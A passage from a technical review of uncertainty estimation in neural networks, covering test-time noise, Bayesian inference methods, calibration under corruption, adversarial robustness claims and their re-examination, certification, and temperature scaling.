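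Fitting a softmax temperature to the validation images raised EfficientNet-B4's NLL on the test images from 0.075 to 0.166. Leaving the temperature at 1 would have avoided this increase, so either the validation images differed from the test images or the procedure was faulty.

Gardoș also reports that entropy perfectly separated this network's errors from its correct answers. In a two-class task, this means every error had lower confidence than every correct answer. But another analysis found errors at about 90% confidence and many correct predictions at lower confidence, so the two results cannot both be right.

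On images from generators absent from the training data, averaging 20 passes with test-time noise lowered ECE instead, from 0.108 to 0.062 for EfficientNet-B4 and from 0.145 to 0.082 for ResNet-18. Accuracy fell by half a percentage point for each model.

### Randomly switched activation functions

Dropout creates variety by removing information from the network. Sarhangzadeh, Shebly and Oner (2026), in *Stochastic Nonlinearities Improve Uncertainty Estimation*, tried a gentler kind of noise, in which every unit stays on but chooses at random between two activation functions. In their classification experiments, each unit used its normal function half the time and SiLU, a smooth relative of the rectified linear unit, the other half. The switching continued at prediction time, and they averaged five passes:

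| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 ECE | MiniImageNet accuracy | MiniImageNet ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 93.5% | 0.011 | 64.7% | 0.067 |
| Deep ensemble of five networks | 94.9% | 0.009 | 70.5% | 0.039 |
| Random switching | 94.6% | 0.009 | 66.9% | 0.031 |

Random switching was more accurate and better calibrated than Monte Carlo dropout on both datasets. On MiniImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, it had a lower ECE than the deep ensemble, but its accuracy was 3.6 points lower. The ensemble needed five training runs instead of one.

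The ranking differed on PathMNIST, a set of tissue images. Switching had the highest accuracy, 95.4% compared with 95.0% for the ensemble, but its ECE was 0.037, about twice the ensemble's 0.018.

When labelling every pixel in microscope images of brain tissue, the method had an ECE of 0.004, compared with 0.035 for Monte Carlo dropout. A combined measure of missed and false detections also improved, from 78.6 to 81.9 out of 100.

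Accuracy and calibration also depended on whether the units in a layer switched together or independently. On CIFAR-10, switching them together gave 93.0% accuracy and an ECE of 0.005, while switching them independently gave 94.7% accuracy and an ECE of 0.009. Independent choices partly cancel out, so a shared choice probably makes the passes differ more and lowers the averaged confidence. Sarhangzadeh and colleagues chose independent switching because it had better accuracy, NLL and Brier score.

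More passes improved calibration, unlike in the deepfake experiments. ECE on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.026 with one pass to 0.009 with five and 0.007 with ten. The results probably differ because single passes were overconfident in this experiment, whereas the deepfake detectors were already underconfident.

Accuracy rose from 93.8% with one pass to 94.7% with five, then fell to 94.4% with ten. NLL rose from 0.162 with five passes to 0.176 with ten. Averaging more passes of the same network should not make the expected NLL worse, so differences of this size are probably due to chance.

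The experiments did not include a network trained with random switching but used without it for prediction, so they cannot show how much of the improvement came from training and how much from averaging.

### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and mean-field inference

Some comparisons use the same network but change how it draws random weights at prediction time. In Sheinkman and Wade's 2025 experiments on networks with one hidden layer, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo was more accurate than mean-field inference but covered the true curve less well.

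The accuracy advantage did not hold in deeper networks. Sheinkman and Wade increased the number of hidden layers from one to six, with 20 units in each. With rectified linear units, both the error and the coverage of mean-field inference generally improved with depth, while Hamiltonian Monte Carlo got worse. Its training time also grew more than fifteenfold. Sheinkman and Wade again suspect that the sampler did not explore the whole posterior.

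They also trained on 370 points from the middle of the curve and tested on 130 points beyond both ends. With rectified linear units and one hidden layer, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo again had lower error than mean-field inference in most cases, but its intervals contained almost none of the true curve. The wide mean-field networks had the best balance of accuracy and uncertainty. Neither method showed the expected rise in uncertainty at a width of 200 units.

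Averaging several mean-field approximations was about as accurate as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and took much less computation. The accuracy advantage of sampling therefore matters less in practice, at least on problems this small.

### Why wide mean-field networks can ignore the data

In Sheinkman and Wade's widest sigmoid networks, mean-field inference reverted to the prior. They attribute this to a result that Coker and others proved in 2022. The result applies to activation functions that are odd, meaning that f(−z) = −f(z), or that become odd after subtracting a constant, as the sigmoid does when ½ is subtracted.

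A simplified version of the argument uses one hidden layer of K units with outputs hᵢ between −1 and 1. The output weights have a prior variance of 1/K, which keeps the network's output on the same scale at every width.

1. Choosing the prior itself as the approximation gives a variational bound that hardly depends on K, and the log-likelihood in the bound cannot exceed a maximum set by the assumed noise. The best approximation therefore has a divergence of at most some constant C, however wide the network is.
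2. If the output weights have means mᵢ, these contribute (K/2) Σ mᵢ² to the divergence. It follows that Σ mᵢ² is at most 2C/K.
3. The weights are independent, so the network's average output is Σ mᵢ E[hᵢ(x)].
4. For an odd activation function, E[hᵢ(x)] is zero under the prior, because positive and negative inputs to the unit are equally likely. The limit on the divergence also keeps Σ E[hᵢ(x)]² below 2C.
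5. The size of the average output is at most the square root of the product of these two limits, which is 2C/√K.

As K grows, the average output approaches zero regardless of the data. The constant part of the sigmoid adds the same amount at every input, so it cannot help the network fit a curve. With more data, C is larger and the collapse requires a wider network.

Rectified linear units avoid this problem because their outputs are never negative. Their average outputs are above zero even under the prior, so Σ E[hᵢ(x)]² grows in proportion to K and cancels the effect of the shrinking weights.

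The mean-field approximation causes the collapse, since the exact posterior of a wide network still depends on the data. Allowing correlations between all the weights would remove the cause, but Sheinkman and Wade estimate that this would take at least 100 times as long as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo in wide networks. In practice, it is better to keep mean-field networks narrow or to avoid sigmoid and tanh units in them.

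### Low-rank and multiplicative weight noise

Toure and Stephens compared mean-field inference, their own low-rank method and rank-one multiplicative noise as ways of making weights random in a network with two hidden layers of 1,200 rectified linear units. The low-rank method built each weight matrix from two much smaller random matrices. Rank-one multiplicative noise kept an ordinary weight matrix and multiplied its rows and columns by random factors.

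All three used noise during training and averaged 50 passes at prediction time. The datasets were MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and FashionMNIST:

| Random weights | MNIST accuracy | MNIST ECE | FashionMNIST accuracy | FashionMNIST ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-field | 98.15% | 0.0082 | 89.21% | 0.0262 |
| Rank-one multiplicative | 98.21% | 0.0187 | 89.07% | 0.0794 |
| Low-rank Gaussian | 97.32% | 0.0104 | 88.69% | 0.0114 |

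On MNIST, multiplicative noise had the highest accuracy and the worst calibration, but it classified only six more images correctly than mean-field inference, out of 10,000. If the two networks shared about half their errors, they would differ on roughly 180 images, and chance would typically produce a gap of about 14. The six-image lead is therefore not good evidence that multiplicative noise was more accurate.

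The gap in ECE is more convincing, because it was in the same direction on both datasets and with four different choices of bins. But its cause may have differed between the datasets. On MNIST, the sampled networks disagreed more under multiplicative noise than under mean-field inference, and the ECE was slightly higher than the error rate, so at least part of the ECE came from underconfidence. On FashionMNIST, the sampled networks hardly disagreed, and the high NLL of 0.69 suggests overconfidence.

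By contrast, the low-rank method improved calibration but lowered accuracy on FashionMNIST. Its ECE was less than half that of mean-field inference, and its accuracy was half a percentage point lower. It also used about one twentieth as many parameters.

Noise at prediction time reduced both accuracy and likelihood in a larger test. Toure and Stephens trained small transformers, the type of network used in language models, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Over four runs, the ordinary network had an average accuracy of 81.2% and an NLL of 0.490, compared with 75.2% and 0.552 for mean-field inference and 80.6% and 0.527 for the low-rank method. Good results on MNIST therefore do not guarantee good results in other networks.

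In air-pollution forecasts for Beijing, a deep ensemble had the lowest average error, 10.45 compared with 10.55 for mean-field inference and 10.63 for the low-rank method, but its intervals contained only 31% of the true values, while those of the other two contained 79%. The intervals from another method, which fits a Gaussian to weights collected late in training, contained 97% but had an average width of 87.

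### Which differences are large enough to trust

The variation between training runs gives a minimum standard for these comparisons. The table sets some of the changes in ECE that Ferianc and colleagues found against the standard deviation over their three runs:

| Training-time noise and test images | Change in ECE | Deviation without noise | Deviation with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing, CIFAR-100 | +0.158 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
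| Dropout, corrupted TinyImageNet | +0.100 | 0.001 | 0.009 |
| Dropout, SVHN | −0.078 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Gaussian weight noise, CIFAR-10 | +0.025 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Dropout, CIFAR-10 | +0.005 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| MixUp, CIFAR-10 | +0.014 | 0.002 | 0.030 |

The effects of label smoothing, Gaussian weight noise and dropout on SVHN and corrupted TinyImageNet are many times larger than the variation between runs. The effect of dropout on CIFAR-10 is too small to matter much even if it is real. The increase with MixUp is less than half the variation between its own runs, so this experiment alone does not show that MixUp harms calibration. Wen and colleagues' experiments with ensembles are stronger evidence for that.

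Several of the 2026 results lack such a standard. Toure and Stephens used one random start for the MNIST and FashionMNIST networks. Sarhangzadeh and colleagues used three for CIFAR-10 and pixel labelling, but not for their other classification tasks. Gardoș checked three starts but reports detailed results for only one.

Even a difference that repeats in every run may depend on how the researchers tuned the noise. Ferianc and colleagues selected settings by NLL, and selecting by accuracy or ECE could have produced different rankings. Their search could have switched label smoothing off by setting its strength to zero, but the chosen setting raised the NLL on CIFAR-100 from 1.85 to 2.18, so the harm may partly reflect a poor choice of strength. Keeping the weight decay fixed may also have put some kinds of noise at a disadvantage, because a network with noise may need less weight decay.

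Sarhangzadeh and colleagues used CIFAR-10 to choose the activation functions and the level of switching, and then reported CIFAR-10 among their main results. Tuning on the same dataset could make the method look somewhat better there than it would on a new one.

Differences between datasets are also hard to separate from differences between networks. Ferianc and colleagues used a fully connected network with four layers of 150 units for SVHN and an 18-layer convolutional network for the other image datasets, so the large benefit of dropout on SVHN could come from the dataset or the network. Their networks without noise also trained without random crops or flips, which are standard in practice and more than halved the error on CIFAR-10. Other kinds of noise might help less in a network that already uses crops and flips.

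## Robustness to corrupted and adversarial inputs

Deployed networks often receive inputs that are blurrier or noisier than their training data, and sometimes people alter inputs on purpose to make a network fail. Ideally, a network would stay accurate in both situations and become less confident whenever its accuracy fell. A network can have any one of these properties without the others. In Ferianc and colleagues' 2023 tests, for example, dropout during training lowered the error on corrupted TinyImageNet photographs but doubled the expected calibration error (ECE).

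### Calibration as corruption increases

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, compared uncertainty methods on increasingly corrupted data. For images, they trained a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer network on ImageNet. They then tested both on 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur and added noise, at five strengths each. Monte Carlo dropout and mean-field variational inference kept their noise on at prediction time and averaged 128 passes, and each deep ensemble had ten networks. The median scores over the corrupted test sets were:

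| Method | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-10 Brier score | ImageNet ECE | ImageNet Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.127 | 0.425 | 0.102 | 0.733 |
| Softmax temperature fitted to clean images | 0.049 | 0.392 | 0.072 | 0.726 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.349 | 0.043 | 0.754 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 0.064 | 0.363 | – | – |
| Deep ensemble | 0.037 | 0.299 | 0.032 | 0.667 |

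With every method, accuracy and calibration got worse as the corruption became stronger. On CIFAR-10, dropout and the deep ensemble had almost the same median ECE, but the ensemble was better calibrated under the worst corruptions. A quarter of the corrupted test sets had an ECE above 0.110 for the ensemble, compared with 0.174 for dropout and 0.288 for the ordinary network.

On ImageNet, test-time dropout improved calibration, with a median ECE less than half that of the ordinary network, but its Brier score and NLL were worse. Those two scores also depend on how well a network tells the classes apart, so dropout probably lost more in that respect than it gained in calibration. Ovadia and colleagues did not tune the settings for ImageNet as they did for the other datasets, and a better dropout rate might have reduced that loss.

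A softmax temperature fitted to clean validation images gave good calibration on clean and mildly corrupted test images, but ECE rose sharply as the corruption became stronger. On a dataset of advertisement clicks with some categories replaced at random, temperature scaling raised the median ECE from 0.097 to 0.113.

The performance of mean-field inference varied most between tasks. On handwritten digits, it had the lowest accuracy on the clean test set but by far the best Brier score on strongly rotated or shifted digits. On the advertisement data, its ECE was 0.254, and the researchers struggled to get it working on ImageNet. Adding noise only to the last layer takes less computation, but it did not help on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Last-layer dropout had a median ECE of 0.136 on these images, slightly worse than using no noise.

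### Why averaging over the posterior can lower accuracy

Dropout, mean-field inference and deep ensembles are all rough approximations to the posterior, but a more exact method can cope worse with corrupted images. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) explains why. Covariate shift means that the inputs change while the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. On the most heavily pixelated CIFAR-10 images, a 20-layer network sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo had an accuracy of 44%, compared with 69% for a single ordinary network, although the sampled network was more accurate on clean images.

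The simplest case is a pixel that never varies. In MNIST, the pixels near the border are black, with value zero, in every image. A first-layer weight attached to such a pixel is always multiplied by zero, so it has no effect on the likelihood, and its posterior is the same as its prior. Ordinary training with weight decay shrinks this weight to zero, but each network drawn from the posterior has a random value for it. If a corruption brightens the border, these random weights affect the prediction.

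Suppose a hidden unit receives 300 of these pixels, and the prior gives each weight a standard deviation of 0.1. If a corruption raises all the pixels to 0.5, the extra input to the unit varies across the sampled networks with a standard deviation of 0.5 × 0.1 × √300, or about 0.87. These contributions would cancel in the average prediction of a linear model, but a rectified linear unit outputs zero when its input is negative, so a unit whose summed input would have been zero now outputs about 0.35 on average.

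The same problem arises in any direction in which the training inputs do not vary. If two neighbouring pixels are always equal, the data determine only the sum of their weights. In the earlier example of two such weights, their difference had a variance of 2 under the exact posterior. If a corruption makes the pixels unequal, the difference between their weights affects the prediction. Convolutional layers apply the same weights across the whole image, so black borders alone need not harm them, but the same problem arises with patterns that hold in every small patch of the training images.

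Izmailov and colleagues tested the explanation by adding noise to MNIST images along the 50 directions in which the training images varied least. The ordinary network was very robust to this noise, but the Bayesian average was not. The two were similarly robust to noise along the 50 directions of greatest variation.

A sampled convolutional network with a heavy-tailed prior did no better than guessing on MNIST digits with added fog or changed brightness, while a deep ensemble stayed above 90% accuracy. The sampled networks did best on rotated, sheared or shifted digits, because these changes largely preserve the patterns in the training data. Lowering the posterior temperature to 0.01 helped against some kinds of noise but made little difference on average.

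Cruder methods avoid much of the harm. Each member of a deep ensemble is trained in the ordinary way, which leaves the undetermined weights near zero, and dropout is close to ordinary training too. In the two-weight example, mean-field inference gave the difference between the weights a variance of only 0.02, an approximation error that makes the network more robust. Mean-field inference does not help with a pixel that is always black, because the variational bound is also highest when the distribution of that pixel's weight matches the prior.

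One remedy is to give the first-layer weights a prior with covariance αΣ + εI, where Σ is the covariance of the training inputs and ε is small. This prior keeps the weights close to zero in directions where the training inputs do not vary. It made the sampled networks competitive with deep ensembles in several tests, but they still did worse than a single network on CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast. The main comparisons in this work measured accuracy, so they do not show whether the sampled networks became less confident when their accuracy fell.

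### A Bayesian network for three-dimensional shapes

*Bayesian 3D Steerable CNNs* (Keripale, Thiagarajan and Ghosh, 2026) reports better accuracy under noise. A steerable network builds its filters from fixed basis functions, chosen so that rotating an object does not change the predicted class. The Bayesian version puts a mean-field Gaussian distribution on the coefficients that combine these functions. Every random draw of the coefficients preserves the rotation invariance because the basis functions guarantee it.

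They trained this network and an ordinary steerable one on clean models of furniture and other objects in ten classes, then added Gaussian noise to the 908 test objects. Up to a noise level of 0.4, the two networks had similar accuracy. At 0.9, the highest level, the Bayesian network scored 81.83% and the ordinary one 75.66%. The gap of about 56 objects is more than three times the variation expected by chance in a test set of this size, but they give no figures for the variation between training runs.

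The network's ECE of 0.0263 comes from the clean test set, and Keripale and colleagues did not measure calibration under noise. Accuracy was 4.5 percentage points lower at the highest noise level than on clean objects. If average confidence stayed the same, the network became 4.5 points more overconfident.

It is also unclear whether the improvement came only from noise during training or also from random weights during prediction. By default, the network predicts with the average weights and draws random ones only when a user asks for uncertainty estimates. The paper does not specify which weights were used in the noise test. If they were the average weights, the improvement came from training-time noise alone.

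### Why researchers expected noise to resist deliberate changes

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make a network misclassify it. Researchers test robustness by limiting how far each pixel may change and searching within that limit for changes that cause misclassification. For CIFAR-10, a common limit is 8 steps on the 0-to-255 brightness scale. Most searches use the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which measures how the loss changes with each pixel.

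Noise seemed a promising defence because it penalises steep slopes during training, so a small change in the input should move the output less. At prediction time, an altered image would also have to fool most of the sampled networks, not just one. A Bayesian neural network should also be uncertain about inputs unlike its training data, which might help detect altered images.

A network that uses noise at prediction time has to be trained with it. *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) found that noise with a standard deviation of just 0.02, added only at prediction time, reduced a network's accuracy to chance. Training with noise restored its accuracy. With that training, stronger noise improved robustness but lowered accuracy on clean images.

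Rakin, He and Fan (2018), in *Parametric Noise Injection*, let training set the noise level. Their method adds Gaussian noise to the weights or activations of each layer, during both training and prediction, and learns one noise scale per layer. With ordinary training, the scales shrank almost to zero and the network got every attacked image wrong. The researchers therefore combined the noise with adversarial training, in which the network learns from inputs altered to raise its loss. The results for a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10 were:

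| Training and prediction | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training without noise | 83.84% | 39.14% |
| Adversarial training with weight noise, on at prediction | 84.89% | 45.94% |
| The same network with noise off at prediction | 85.48% | 31.45% |

The network trained with noise was less robust than one trained without it when the noise was switched off at test time. In this case, the apparent benefit came entirely from test-time noise, not from better weights. The drop in robustness was smaller in larger networks, and a 56-layer network trained with noise kept a slight advantage with the noise off.

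Liu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adv-BNN*, trained a network with a mean-field Gaussian distribution over its weights, replacing the training inputs in the variational bound with adversarially altered ones. They weighted the divergence from the prior by at most 1, which amounts to tempering the likelihood with T ≤ 1. On CIFAR-10, they reported accuracy under attack 14 percentage points higher than with ordinary adversarial training.

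### How random gradients exaggerate robustness

A noisy network has noisy gradients. Suppose that slightly brightening a pixel raises the loss at an average rate of 0.1, but the rate varies between passes with a standard deviation of 1. A single pass then gives the right direction only 54% of the time, and averaging 25 passes raises this to 69%. A search that relies on single passes may therefore miss harmful changes that exist within the limit, a problem researchers call gradient obfuscation.

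Two later studies repeated the tests with averaged gradients. Zimmermann (2019), in *Comment on Adv-BNN*, examined the Bayesian method on STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, trained 50-layer networks with Parametric Noise Injection on 100 ImageNet classes. The table gives accuracy under attack for two limits on the change in each pixel, as a share of the brightness range. All the networks had adversarial training:

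| Method | Limit | Without noise | With noise, single-pass gradients | With noise, averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adv-BNN | 0.035 | 30.6% | 37.6% | 30.3% |
| Adv-BNN | 0.07 | 10.8% | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| Parametric Noise Injection | 0.008 | 65.4% | 70.3% | 62.7% |
| Parametric Noise Injection | 0.016 | 50.9% | 60.6% | 44.5% |

With single-pass gradients, noise seemed to improve robustness in every row. With averaged gradients, noise made no real difference in the first row and reduced robustness in the others. This included the last row, even though noise raised accuracy on clean images there from 78.1% to 82.0%.

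Rakin and colleagues argued that their results did not depend on obfuscated gradients, because their method passed a checklist of five common warning signs and withstood longer searches. Popovic and colleagues conclude that passing the checklist is not enough to rule out obfuscated gradients. Popovic and colleagues used different data and a different training procedure, so their figures do not directly correct the original CIFAR-10 results.

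Zimmermann also used averaged gradients when training the Bayesian network. Its accuracy under attack rose to 31.2% at the smaller limit and 13.4% at the larger one, slightly above that of the network without noise. Zimmermann suggests that the choice of training settings may explain this advantage.

### A theorem for infinitely wide networks

Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, offered a theoretical reason to expect robustness. They proved that, under certain conditions, the gradient of the loss averages to zero over the posterior for almost every input x that could come from the data distribution:

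E[∇ₓL(x,w) | D] = 0

A search that follows this average gradient then has no direction to go in. The theorem requires several conditions:

- The network is infinitely wide.
- The amount of training data is infinite, and training has fully converged.
- The prior is uninformative, such as a uniform or very wide Gaussian distribution.
- The average is over the true posterior.
- The possible inputs form a smooth surface, which may have fewer dimensions than the space of all images.

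The proof has two main steps. First, under these conditions, every network in the posterior fits the data perfectly everywhere on the surface, so the loss can change only in directions that leave it. Second, the slopes in those directions cancel when averaged over the posterior. The data do not determine these slopes, so for every network with a slope of, say, 5, there is an equally probable one with a slope of −5 that makes the same predictions on the surface.

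The directions that the posterior leaves undetermined in the theorem are the same ones that cause harm in Izmailov and colleagues' account of corrupted images. Both results can hold because the theorem concerns the average gradient at the original input, while a corruption moves the input a finite distance. For example, the function t² has zero slope at t = 0 but rises on both sides. A zero average gradient therefore does not rule out harmful changes to the input.

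Carbone and colleagues acknowledged that real networks do not meet the conditions exactly, but they expected much of the protection to remain. In their experiments on MNIST and FashionMNIST, the average gradient shrank as they sampled more networks. On MNIST, they reported 97.0% accuracy under a multi-step attack for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and 93.8% for mean-field inference.

### Re-examining the claims for Bayesian networks

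Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, checked the code behind those figures and found three errors:

- The search averaged the gradients of the separate networks' losses, when it should have used the gradient of the loss of their averaged prediction.
- Very large scores caused numerical overflow, which set the gradient to zero for many images.
- The code applied the softmax function twice. With ten classes, this turns even a prediction made with complete certainty into a probability of 23%.

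After correcting the errors, they found that accuracy under attack was 2.19% for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and 0.07% for mean-field inference. They accept the theorem but conclude that it does not explain how finite networks behave.

Two other studies had similar faults. A 2018 study reported that the epistemic uncertainty of Monte Carlo dropout helped to detect adversarial examples, but its code cropped the noisy comparison images wrongly, let information leak between test images through the normalisation layers, and applied softmax twice. With these errors fixed, detection was no better than chance. A 2021 study tested its defence against attacks that used gradients from one randomly chosen network, and its reported robustness also disappeared once this was corrected.

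Feng and colleagues then ran their own tests with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, Monte Carlo dropout, mean-field inference and function-space variational inference, which measures the divergence from the prior in the network's outputs instead of its weights. All four kept their noise on at prediction time and averaged 100 draws. For networks with four layers, accuracy on clean images and under a multi-step attack was:

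| Method | MNIST, clean | MNIST, attacked | FashionMNIST, clean | FashionMNIST, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 99.3% | 0.6% | 92.3% | 6.7% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 99.4% | 0.5% | 93.0% | 5.4% |
| Mean-field inference | 99.2% | 0.6% | 92.6% | 5.5% |
| Function-space inference | 99.3% | 0.6% | 92.6% | 5.5% |
| Ordinary network | 99.3% | 1.1% | 92.3% | 8.0% |

No Bayesian method was more robust than the ordinary network. Results on CIFAR-10 were similar, and 18-layer networks scored between 4% and 6% under attack whether or not they were Bayesian. None of these networks was trained adversarially, because the aim was to test whether Bayesian averaging alone is enough to make a network robust.

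A second task tested whether uncertainty could identify the adversarial images. Half of the test images were clean and half were adversarial, and the network refused to classify the images with the highest predictive entropy. The score was the accuracy on the remaining images, averaged over refusal rates from 0% to 99%. A perfect detector would score 87.5%, random refusal 50% and the worst possible detector 12.5%.

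When MNIST images were altered to reduce both accuracy and uncertainty, dropout scored 27%, mean-field inference 20% and function-space inference 18%. These networks were more certain about the altered images than about the clean ones. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo scored 60%, better than random refusal, although Feng and colleagues describe all the methods as failing. It scored 41% on FashionMNIST.

In the third task, half of the images came from a different dataset, so the network should have refused to classify them. Without an attack, all four methods scored about 84% on MNIST. After small changes to the unfamiliar images, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo scored 47% and the others between 15% and 20%, because they now refused the familiar images first. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo therefore preserved more of the uncertainty but did not protect accuracy.

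Random noise did almost no harm by comparison. When the researchers added Gaussian noise to half of the MNIST images, with a standard deviation equal to the attack's limit, the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo score was 99.95%, compared with 99.98% on clean images alone. A network that withstands random noise may therefore still fail on nearly every deliberately altered image.

### Certified bounds

A failed search shows only that one method found no harmful change. Certification instead proves that none exists within a stated limit. Wicker, Patane and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*, define two properties for a set T of possible inputs and a set S of safe outputs. Probabilistic robustness is the posterior probability of drawing a network that is safe for every input in T:

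P_safe(T,S) = Prob(f(x,w) is in S for all x in T), with w drawn from the posterior

Decision robustness concerns the averaged prediction, and requires the final decision to be safe for every input in T.

The method calculates bounds by taking a range of values for each weight and pixel and working out the range of possible outputs layer by layer. If a weight lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and its input between 0.4 and 0.6, their product must lie between 0.36 and 0.66. If every output in the final range is safe, then every network in that region of weights is safe. Adding up the posterior probabilities of separate safe regions gives a lower bound on probabilistic robustness.

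For decision robustness, suppose that regions with a total probability of 0.85 give the correct class a probability of at least 0.9 for every input change within the limit. Even if all the other networks gave that class zero, the average would be at least 0.765, so in a two-class task no such change can alter the decision.

The same method can also give bounds on confidence. For one photograph of a speed-limit sign, Wicker and colleagues proved that the probability of the correct class stayed above 0.81 for every permitted change. For a meaningless sign, they proved that neither class could reach 0.75, so no permitted change could produce a confident prediction. These bounds do not show that the network is calibrated.

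The guarantees apply to the approximate posterior that the network uses, whether it comes from sampling or variational inference. A network that the method cannot prove safe may still be safe, because the calculated ranges are often wider than the true ones.

Certification has so far worked only at a small scale. In the 2023 experiments, checking a property of a network with about 5,000 parameters took less than a second. The largest example was a two-class traffic-sign network with 471,000 parameters, trained adversarially and certified for pixel changes of up to 2/255. Tests on CIFAR-10 usually allow changes of up to 8/255 and often use 18-layer networks with about 11 million parameters.

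## Repairing calibration while keeping accuracy

When the most accurate noise level gives poorly calibrated probabilities, an engineer may be able to improve calibration without losing accuracy. Some repairs rescale the probabilities after training and leave the network unchanged. Others change the noise, the training loss or the number of networks, which takes more computation and can also change accuracy.

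### Softmax temperature scaling

The cheapest repair divides all of a network's scores by one positive number τ, the softmax temperature:

p(class c) = exp(z_c/τ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ/τ)

A τ above 1 lowers confidence and a τ below 1 raises it. The posterior temperature changes which weights the network draws, but τ acts only on finished scores. *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023) describes the usual procedure, which has four steps:

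1. Train the network in the ordinary way, then freeze its weights.
2. Compute its scores on labelled examples held out from training.
3. Find the τ that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood (NLL) on those examples.
4. Divide the scores by this τ in every later prediction.

Temperature scaling cannot change the class that a single network predicts. Dividing the scores by a positive number τ and taking exponentials both preserve their order, and every class has the same denominator. With scores of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for fox, setting τ = 2 changes the probabilities from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. Cat still ranks first, so accuracy stays the same. In 2017, Guo and colleagues concluded that temperature scaling was the simplest and fastest of the methods they tested, and often the most effective.

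Setting the derivative of the NLL to zero shows what the fitted τ achieves. At the best τ, the average score of the true class equals the average score that the network's own probabilities predict:

average of z_y = average of Σ_c p(c) z_c

An overconfident network puts too much probability on its highest scores, so the right side is too large, and raising τ lowers it. Because τ is a single number, it can satisfy only one condition, so temperature scaling corrects the overall level of confidence but may leave gaps between confidence and accuracy at particular confidence levels.

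More flexible methods have more parameters to fit. Vector scaling gives each class its own factor, and matrix scaling multiplies the scores by a full matrix, which has 10,000 entries for 100 classes. *Calibration of Neural Networks* (2023) warns that matrix scaling can overfit when there are many classes, because the held-out set is usually small. Both methods can also change the predicted class. *Parameterized Temperature Scaling for Boosting the Expressive Power in Post-Hoc Uncertainty Calibration* (2021) describes a compromise that takes a weighted sum of the predictions at three temperatures: a fitted one, 1 and infinity. The sum keeps the classes in order because the first two predictions do and the third gives every class the same probability.

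### The held-out data

The examples used to fit τ must be held out from training. A large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, so fitting τ to them would make the network far too confident on new examples.

The held-out examples used for recalibration must also resemble the data the network will be used on. With 5,000 held-out examples and an accuracy of 90%, the standard error of the measured accuracy is only about 0.4 percentage points. But if accuracy falls to 80% on blurred images while average confidence stays at 90%, the network is 10 points overconfident, and adding more sharp images to the held-out set would not correct this. This is why a temperature fitted to clean images worked poorly on strongly corrupted ones in Ovadia and colleagues' 2019 tests.

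When noise is used at test time, engineers should also fit τ with the same number of random passes they will use later, because this number affects confidence.

### Scaling before or after averaging

When a prediction averages S random passes, there are two places to apply τ. Scaling first gives

(1/S) Σₛ softmax(zₛ/τ)

The second method averages first to get the probabilities p̄, then raises them to the power 1/τ and rescales them to add up to one. Unlike the first method, it cannot change the predicted class, because raising probabilities to a positive power keeps them in order.

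Suppose three passes of a yes-or-no classifier have logits of 8, −2 and −2. The average probability of yes is 0.41, so the prediction is no. With τ = 2, the logits become 4, −1 and −1, the average rises to 0.51, and the prediction changes to yes. Averaging first and then applying τ = 2 gives 0.46, which is still no. Applying τ first changes the prediction because a probability cannot exceed 1, so at τ = 1 a logit of 8 raises the average little more than a logit of 4 would. A high τ shrinks the logits into the range where their size affects the probability, while a very low τ turns the average into a majority vote.

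In 2020, Laves and colleagues applied temperature scaling to networks with Gaussian dropout, which multiplies no units by zero but adds random noise of matching variance to each layer's output. The dropout rate was 0.2, the noise stayed on at prediction time, and each prediction averaged 25 passes. They fitted τ on 5,000 validation images and compared it with two alternatives. One was an auxiliary network, which learns a more complicated correction of the scores. The other was a confidence penalty, a term in the training loss that rewards spread-out predictions. The classwise expected calibration errors (ECE) were:

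| Dataset and network | No repair | Temperature scaling | Auxiliary network | Confidence penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | 0.045 | 0.020 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121 | 0.101 | 0.031 | 0.030 | 0.085 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-101 | 0.205 | 0.108 | 0.329 | 0.146 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-169 | 0.324 | 0.129 | 0.489 | 0.156 |
| SVHN, ResNet-34 | 0.024 | 0.015 | 0.013 | 0.091 |
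| SVHN, DenseNet-121 | 0.029 | 0.021 | 0.015 | 0.075 |

Temperature scaling lowered the error in all six cases. The auxiliary network did slightly better in three of them but failed on CIFAR-100, where it classified every calibration image correctly, a clear sign of overfitting. The confidence penalty made the three best-calibrated networks much worse, probably because they had little overconfidence to remove.

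On SVHN, temperature scaling lowered the classwise ECE but raised the uncertainty calibration error, which compares entropy with the error rate. Laves and colleagues suggest using a larger calibration set or leaving a well-calibrated network unscaled.

They also state that temperature scaling does not affect accuracy, but their method scales each pass before averaging, which may change accuracy. In comments published with the paper, a reviewer pointed out that one can instead scale the averaged prediction, whether it comes from dropout or an ensemble.

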